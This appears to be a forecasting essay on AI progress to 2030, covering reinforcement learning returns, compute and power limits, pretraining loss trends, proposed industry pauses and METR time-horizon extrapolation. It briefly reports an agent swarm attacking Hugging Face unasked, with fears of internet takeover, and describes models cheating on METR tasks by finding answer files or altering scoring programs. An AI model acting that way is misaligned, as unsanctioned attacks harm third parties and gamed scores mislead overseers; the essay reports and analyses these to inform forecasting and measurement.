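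Better methods probably also contributed. Ord had based his estimate of the returns partly on two charts from the launch of o1. In these charts, a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while a hundred times more computation per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that the slope depends on the method. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the newest method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with much less computation than OpenAI used.

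Some developers were also still increasing this training. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta's August statement that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks". Meta released its first model in this series only in April, so it may have had more room to scale up than its rivals. The leading companies publish too little about their computation for outsiders to work out how much room they have left.

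Epoch AI had allowed for this in 2025, saying that models might keep improving quickly if better data and algorithms, rather than computation, had caused most of the gains. The argument is still good evidence that one source of rapid progress is running down, but poor evidence of when gains in scores will slow.

### At most one bit per attempt

Ord's other argument for a slowdown is that a model can learn little from each attempt. His *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that during most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

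In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens on a competition problem before it gets any feedback. On a software task that takes a person an hour or two, it may write a million. If the grading program reports only success or failure, the model receives at most one bit of information. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for the competition problem and 0.000001 for the software task, which is 30,000 times and 3 million times less, respectively, than in pretraining.

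One bit is also the best case. A post from the Dwarkesh Podcast points out that most of training yields far less per attempt. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is 50%, 0.29 when p is 5%, and 0.01 when p is one in a thousand. If the model nearly always fails, another failure tells it almost nothing.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn. A grader that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a program works is always relevant to writing programs, while much of the internet consists of carelessly worded comments that are not useful to predict.

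The ratio also can't explain diminishing returns by itself. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation for the same information, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but be just as steep. The curve becomes flatter only if the information per token keeps falling, as it does when developers move to longer tasks. This makes the argument more worrying for month-long projects than for competition mathematics.

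Ord's argument led him to a more specific prediction, that reinforcement learning would produce deep ability in the subjects developers train on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere than pretraining had produced. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this. The speed-up that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, but companies chose to train on those subjects, and they are also the easiest to measure. As evidence against the prediction, Astra coped with hidden ARC-AGI-3 games whose rules it had never seen.

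Results from controlled experiments are also mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Which skills transfer to other tasks seems to depend on the starting model as well as the training.

### New ability or better reliability?

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time before training and 60% afterwards has become much more useful, though it could already solve the problem. If reinforcement learning only raises success rates on problems a model can already solve, the starting model limits how much training can improve it.

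Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, without extending the range of problems they could solve. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted the problems solved at least once. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

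Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In an invented example, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training. Training teaches it to rely on the approach that works for A, so it now solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve A and have a 98% chance of solving B, while the new model would solve only A.

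Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the starting model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 out of 25. They also found that the starting models assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one added new patterns of reasoning.

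One reply is that the training was too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a small model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, which sets the problems a model practises at each stage. A sensible curriculum could help with problems that are too hard at first, since learning to solve easier ones may enable the model to solve them later.

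Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can either lower or raise the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, their trained models usually solved fewer mathematics problems than the starting models, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a task the starting model rarely managed, training raised the share of problems with at least one success from 34% to 51%. In another case, adding coding problems to the training reversed its effect on a coding benchmark.

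The study also compared the methods the model used before and after training on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that did not appear in the starting model's 16 attempts. On one coding question, the starting model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search, a much faster technique, in 11 of its 16.

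Those methods may not be new, however. If a model uses a method in 5% of its attempts, there is a 44% chance that the method won't appear in a sample of 16. The BoxNet result has the same weakness, because reinforcement learning can raise the number of solved problems just by making rare successes more common. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to once in 500, that chance rises to 87%.

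Counting successes over many attempts can't settle the dispute. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, but they reply that their starting models succeed within a practical number of attempts. That is a fair answer for competition problems, but a weaker one for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and doesn't correct its mistakes, will finish a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 13% of the time. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore make a practically impossible task one that the model sometimes completes.

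Most of the evidence, which comes from fairly small open models, favours the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable at using methods they can already find. Greater reliability alone could probably still improve performance on long tasks a lot, so this conclusion is less pessimistic for forecasts than it sounds. Progress on tasks that need an idea the starting model would practically never produce may depend more on better pretraining.

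### Where the model has nothing to learn from

The most obvious gap in this training is work that nobody can grade quickly, such as choosing a research question. Developers can pay people for examples or judgments, but this costs much more than grading answers with a program. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data to improve Muse Spark's answers about health.

Checkable tasks can also reward bad reasoning if the checker looks only at the final answer. If a model correctly guesses the formula in the problem of the ant on the cube, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to guess from a pattern in later problems, where the pattern may not hold. Lean avoids this by checking every step, but most subjects have no equivalent.

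Another limit is the supply of problems. A model learns most from problems it solves only some of the time, so developers need harder ones as their models improve. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that finding, writing or generating enough varied problems might become difficult even if companies had computation to spare.

Long projects provide little training signal for the machine time they use. If a project takes an AI a week and the only feedback is success or failure, a group of 16 attempts uses 16 weeks of machine time and provides at most 16 bits of information. If all 16 fail, the group provides no training signal. A developer can divide the project into parts that each have their own test, but the model then practises the parts without learning to decide which part to do next.

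## What could slow progress, from power supply to deliberate pauses

Each generation of AI models has generally taken much more computation to train than the one before. That growth needs electricity, chips and money, and any of them could run short before 2030. How much a shortage would delay progress depends on how quickly developers learn to get more out of the same computation. Companies or governments could also slow progress on purpose.

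### Effective compute

Effective compute is the physical computation used in training, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A new method that gets the same result with a third of the computation raises effective compute as much as tripling the number of chips.

Suppose physical computation grows fivefold each year and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold each year. If physical computation only doubles each year, effective compute still grows sixfold.

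Ability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the best way to compare these rates is to ask how long each takes to deliver the same multiple:

| Physical growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective growth per year | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 20 months |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 31 months |
| None | 3 times | 3 times | 50 months |
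| 2 times | 7.5 times | 15 times | 20 months |

A severe slowdown in physical growth would make the next hundredfold gain take about 50% longer. Efficiency would have to grow 7.5-fold a year, instead of threefold, to prevent any delay.

In practice the two factors are linked. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips, so a chip shortage would probably slow both. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

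Growth in computing has been uneven. Epoch AI's 2025 figure for growth in total training computation at the leading companies was about four times a year. Rough estimates suggest that a pretraining run on the hardware of 2028 to 2030 would use about 900 times as much computation as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That is growth of 3.9 times a year if the run happens in 2028, but 2.6 times a year if it happens in 2030.

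### Why efficiency estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

A chip shortage would matter much less if efficiency grew 60-fold a year than if it grew 3-fold. If growth in physical computing power fell from 5-fold to 2-fold a year, progress would slow by 16% with 60-fold efficiency growth and by 34% with 3-fold. Much of the disagreement about how fast efficiency grows comes from people measuring different things.

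The highest estimates generally measure catch-up, or how much less computation a developer needs to reproduce an ability another model already has. That developer knows the ability is possible, can train on the stronger model's answers, and can aim at the benchmarks used for the comparison. A developer trying to build the best model has none of these advantages, so a catch-up rate of 60 is a poor guide to how fast the best models can improve without more chips.

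Estimates also differ in whether they count better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the best-known public training recipe and text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, the newer data made training 12.0 times more efficient, while the newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. An estimate that holds the data fixed would therefore miss most of the gain.

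If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or only 1.9 times a year, below even the usual low estimate of 3. But the experiment used at most 10¹⁹ calculations per model, and some methods save more at larger scales. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, puts Grok 4's training at about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, 30 million times as many. Patel and Han also used only published methods and left out everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produced much of the recent progress.

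A figure closer to 3 than to 60 is probably the better assumption for the frontier, at least until AI does a larger share of the research.

### Electricity and money

The largest training sites planned for a single company in 2026 draw about one gigawatt, roughly what 800,000 American homes use on average. A site that size needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and either can take years to build. Models trained on these sites should keep appearing through 2027.

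The next step would be five-gigawatt sites, which informed estimates in 2025 considered possible but uncertain in 2028 and more likely between 2029 and 2031. If the largest sites go from one gigawatt in 2026 to five in 2028, their power grows by a factor of 2.2 a year. If that takes until 2031, the factor is 1.4. Computation can grow faster than power because newer chips do more calculation per watt, but chips would need to improve very quickly for computation to keep growing fivefold a year.

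A five-gigawatt site would cost about $200 billion on the same estimates: $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for half a gigawatt.

Another fivefold increase, to 25 gigawatts, would cost $1 trillion at the same price per gigawatt. A company could hardly justify that without revenue on a similar scale, so money may well limit growth in the early 2030s even if the electricity is available.

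Funding could run short earlier if investors lose confidence. Anthropic's flotation in November set a record, but its shares fell below the offer price of $83 before recovering to almost $99 by 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A few days of trading are weak evidence of whether the company could fund a site of this size.

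### Chips and memory

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model with 30 trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up 30 terabytes, while Nvidia's 72-chip systems of 2025 and 2026 hold about 14 to 20 terabytes. A developer can spread a model over several systems, but data moves more slowly between systems than within one, which makes every token more expensive.

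This is a problem for training as well as for serving users, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts. *AI in 2025* cites Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, as saying that high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory) severely limit the use of models with even 4 trillion weights. He expected models with about 30 trillion weights to be impractical on Nvidia hardware until late 2028, when a system with roughly 147 terabytes of memory was due. He thought Google's Ironwood chips might make them practical in late 2026.

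The memory limit therefore affects some companies before others, and helps explain why the growth of pretraining seemed to stop in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines that scaling was dead, and the disappointment with OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 that February. *AI in 2025* estimates that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computation as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Developers soon lost access to the model. *AI in 2025* argues that giant models were too expensive to run on the hardware of the time, and that the scaling laws, which relate computation to prediction error, had not broken down.

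### Data and practice problems

Given the finding that most efficiency gains came from data, progress can continue without many more chips if developers can keep improving their data. But some of these improvements can happen only once. A company that replaces careless forum posts with step-by-step solutions by mathematicians gets a large gain the first time, and a smaller one from adding more solutions of the same kind.

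Developers reportedly spend billions of dollars on training material written by people. AI can generate more problems where software can check the answers, but good practice tasks for long projects are still scarce. No one has a good basis for naming a year when data will run out, and it will probably run out at different times in different subjects, with mathematics among the last.

### Does pretraining still pay?

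The best public evidence is a series of results OpenAI published in November, which shows how well 13 models predict text from the company's own codebase. The figures are logarithms of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which began to solve open mathematics problems one after another, scored about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5 and the later model's about 2.1. These numbers are small because much of a computer program is easy to predict. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

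*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but would take about one year at the later rate.

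In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says the figures confirm that pretraining still works, and he is very probably right about that. The new rate is much less certain to last.

In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a good explanation for why the steep fall may not continue. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, but its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. In early 2026 it solved its problems with large training runs and could apply all the improvements and chips at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, the steep fall is mostly a backlog clearing, and the rate should drop again once it has cleared.

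GPT-4.5's score supports this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had therefore already reached that level with one very large and expensive model, and part of the 2026 improvement was reaching it again with a model worth selling.

OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only a smaller part to AI automating the work. It does say, however, that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

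Measurement may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. A tokenizer that uses longer tokens produces fewer of them, but each is harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the earlier decline looks shallower than it was, which would make the contrast with 2026 too sharp. But a switch in 2024 can't explain a fall that began two years later.

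On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows prediction error falling over time at Anthropic too, so the improvement isn't unique to OpenAI's code. The two companies' values aren't directly comparable, because developers use different test text and training data.

OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A developer at 0.76 would take five or six months to reach that range at the 2026 rate, or about three years at the earlier rate.

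### How much delay would a pause cause?

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had deliberately delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't satisfactory by then. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and also paused the general release of new frontier models.

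To slow recursive self-improvement, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

These are the delays that the main proposals could cause, using their own figures:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build others | Adopted by Anthropic | Up to 2 weeks per model |
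| Later start to pretraining | Under way at Anthropic | At least 6 weeks, once |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Proposed for legislation | Up to 2 or 3 months per model |
| Coordinated pacing | Proposed, with no agreed limit | Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" |
| Common limits on prediction error | Proposed by OpenAI | Open-ended |

A waiting period before researchers can use a new model usually delays progress by less than its full length, since they can carry on with the previous model. METR found that AI had made Anthropic's progress nearly twice as fast. Even if a single new model were responsible for that entire speedup, the company would still work at about half speed while it waited. A 14-day wait would then delay progress by about seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about 30 to 45.

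The wait would matter more if models did nearly all the research. If a new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, a 90-day wait would delay research by 81 days. However quickly models worked, they could help build a better successor only about four times a year, compared with 26 times for a 14-day wait. The 90-day wait would therefore substantially limit a runaway process, while the 14-day wait would mainly give staff time to look for problems.

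A delay at one company also doesn't necessarily delay the frontier. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that Anthropic was due to start pretraining its next model. A forecast about the world's best model should move six weeks later only if Anthropic would have built that model and no rival releases a comparable one in the meantime.

### Will companies or governments agree to more?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down. AI had been helping to improve AI much faster since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

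He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to using outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the evaluators aren't getting the full access promised, in part because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Without good access, outsiders can't confirm that a company is keeping to a delay.

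The second step has advanced mainly through proposals. OpenAI suggested that developers agree not to reduce their models' prediction error below a given level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but argued that this one has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The measure misses progress after pretraining, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much better at reasoning. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

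That support is unlikely to come quickly in the United States. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, is voluntary. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, although the US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

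Congress may be more willing to regulate AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders want legislation. But until January 2029 a bill needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which would take many Republican votes.

The proposals also differ greatly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and thresholds for further progress, but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

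A forecaster should therefore expect companies' current voluntary measures to delay progress by weeks or a few months, and treat a delay of a year or more as a separate possibility that depends on politics. Another serious incident could make the longer delay much more likely. Averaging the two would be misleading, because a delay of intermediate length may be less likely than either.

### A slowdown from 2027?

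Several sources of rapid growth may fade at about the same time. Much of the easy growth in reinforcement learning is over, OpenAI may have worked through its backlog in pretraining, and the next large step in power may not come until 2029 or later. Efficiency would have to grow faster than its current threefold a year to make up the difference.

A power shortage should affect new models only from about 2028, though, because models trained on the one-gigawatt sites will still be coming out in 2027. A marked slowdown that year would need another cause, such as the end of the backlog or a coordinated delay.

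AI could instead find efficiency gains faster than people have. OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, because its models' mathematical ability rose just as suddenly. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, though Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

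Mathematics is an imperfect precedent for AI research. A model can search for a proof and check it on a modest number of chips, whereas an idea for better pretraining may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Researchers need large training runs to find out, and a shortage of computing power would restrict those runs. AI could still help a lot by choosing more useful experiments.

Rapid progress therefore looks more likely to continue through 2027 than to stall, and a slowdown becomes more plausible from 2028 if efficiency gains don't speed up. OpenAI's series offers an early test. A year after reaching 0.76, the company would be at about 0.74 if the rate returned to its earlier level, or about 0.60 if the 2026 rate continued. A result near 0.74 would favour the backlog explanation, unless the models were approaching the unknown floor set by the randomness of the text. OpenAI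 points out that close to that floor, even small improvements in prediction could bring large gains in ability.

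## Extrapolating task length and capability scores

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to support a forecast several years ahead, so forecasters often rely on two measures that have lasted longer, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The date they get by extending either trend depends heavily on which models they include, what success rate they require, and whether they assume the pace of improvement will change.

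### Timing people, then models

METR begins by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, on self-contained tasks that a program can score. It pays them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

METR measures the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it lacks usable timings.

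Each model then attempts every task six times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) writes the curve in a convenient form, given here with logarithms to base 2:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI formula. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. Every doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β.

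Here is the curve for an invented model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The model's 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. The model also doesn't have an even chance at every four-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

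A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### From four minutes to a working week

These are the 50% time horizons of some of the leading models since GPT-4:

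| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | |
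| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | |

The values for o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Those for GPT-4, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, a revision that METR published in January 2026. These four values are slightly out of date because in March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

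The January revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave these doubling times:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(METR did not test the oldest models again, so the first row uses their old values in both columns.)

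The estimated doubling time for task length since 2023 fell by a fifth just because METR changed its test tasks. The estimated task length for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This widened GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, so the doubling time between the two models fell from 6.2 months to 4.9.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements again, using tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. The update also covers tasks that depend on judgment, where models did much worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year, and that it is now about a working week for Astra and other recent models.

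This report is second-hand, but it fits the earlier figures. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra is 3.5 doublings ahead of GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. That gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, though the two models' values come from different sets of tasks.

### Why the highest values are unreliable

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model fails at enough of the longer tasks. By early 2026, there were too few long tasks for this. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that none of the measured times is longer than 18.5 hours.

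Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 at least some of the time, four of them reliably, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on the assumed steepness of the curve, β. Suppose a model completes 70% of tasks that take 16 hours, and METR has no longer tasks. The curve reaches 50% at 37 hours if β is 0.7, but at 69 hours if β is 0.4. The results on the existing tasks may be too noisy to distinguish these two curves.

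This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the November rate. The central estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older, and Lee says this helped create an impression of acceleration. With an interval that wide, some or all of the apparent leap could be noise. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

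The six attempts at each task provide less information than they seem to. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of six would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. METR would therefore learn more from a new task than from another attempt at the same one, which often repeats what it already knows.

Cheating makes the problem worse. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by finding the answer file or altering the scoring program. METR searches for such attempts with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the score. In January, it also removed or rewrote some tasks that were too easy to cheat on.

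How METR counts cheating can matter a lot when there are few long tasks. Suppose a model passes six of ten 16-hour tasks but cheats on three of the six. With a β of 0.7, these tasks alone would give three different horizons:

| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60% | 24 hours |
| Leave out | 43% | 12 hours |
| Count as failures | 30% | 7 hours |

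None of these is clearly right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded if the shortcut had not been there.

METR's new tasks should help with the ceiling, but timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks is expensive, so more of the chart has to rely on estimates of how long tasks take people. Astra's time horizon of a working week is probably better evidence that the horizon has kept growing quickly than of its exact length.

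### When would a model reach a working month?

A full-time month is about 167 working hours. Starting from 16 hours, a model needs

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

to get there. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 12 months. At seven months, METR's original estimate from March 2025, it takes about 24. Counted from May 2026, the dates are May 2027 and May 2028. Starting from Astra's working week in September instead gives April 2027 at the fast rate and November 2027 at the slow one.

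The forecast depends on which models are included. With the doubling times from January, task length grows from 16 to 167 hours in 10 months if the forecaster includes only models from 2024 onwards, 15 months with models from 2023 onwards, and 22 months with the whole series. A short window detects a change of pace sooner, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual model can skew the trend. A long window is more stable but includes years in which developers used different methods.

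If the faster pace came from a temporary surge in reinforcement learning, as *METR Time Horizons* argues, the long window is a better guide to 2028 than the short one, even though the short window has predicted 2026 better.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that reliability has been the main problem with these systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR initially estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

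The gap between those two values also happens to be 3.4 doublings. If it stayed constant, models would reach a working month at 80% about 12 months after reaching it at 50%, or about 24 months after at the slower rate. The same starting point gives dates from May 2027 to May 2030.

The 80% horizon is a weaker measurement, however. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't move separately. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the method's main developers, explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at very hard tasks. The improvement makes the fitted curve less steep, which lowers the success rate it estimates for easy tasks.

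METR can't give a horizon for 99% success. Kwa estimates that doing so would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no model could succeed more than 98% of the time, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

**The shape of the trend.** There is a simple argument for expecting exponential growth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers a task of n independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε. The number of steps at which the whole task succeeds with probability q is

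n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε.

A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that to 138. Because halving the error rate doubles the horizon, the horizon grows exponentially if errors fall by a constant percentage each year.

The model is too simple to rely on heavily, though. It implies that the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was about an eleventh. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty, or the errors aren't independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) adds that a time-horizon curve can't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Finding this out requires repeated runs and further assumptions that, according to the study, METR's data do not verify.

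Growth could also become faster than exponential. An AI that could do anything a human can, given enough time, would arguably have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Here is what happens if each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before, starting at 16 hours and 3.6 months:

| Time for each doubling | To a working month (167 hours) | To a working year (2,000 hours) |
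|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 11 months | 19 months |
| Stays the same | 12 months | 25 months |
| Rises by 10% | 14 months | 34 months |

The three trends are almost the same for the first year, but the dates when they reach tasks that take a working year are spread over 15 months. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. Kwa points out that changing a similar assumption in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move its date for an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on which value is right.

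METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects an S-curve because, until growth visibly slows, small differences in the data lead to completely different predictions of where the curve will level off. That is a good reason not to fit an S-curve yet, but it isn't evidence that growth won't slow.

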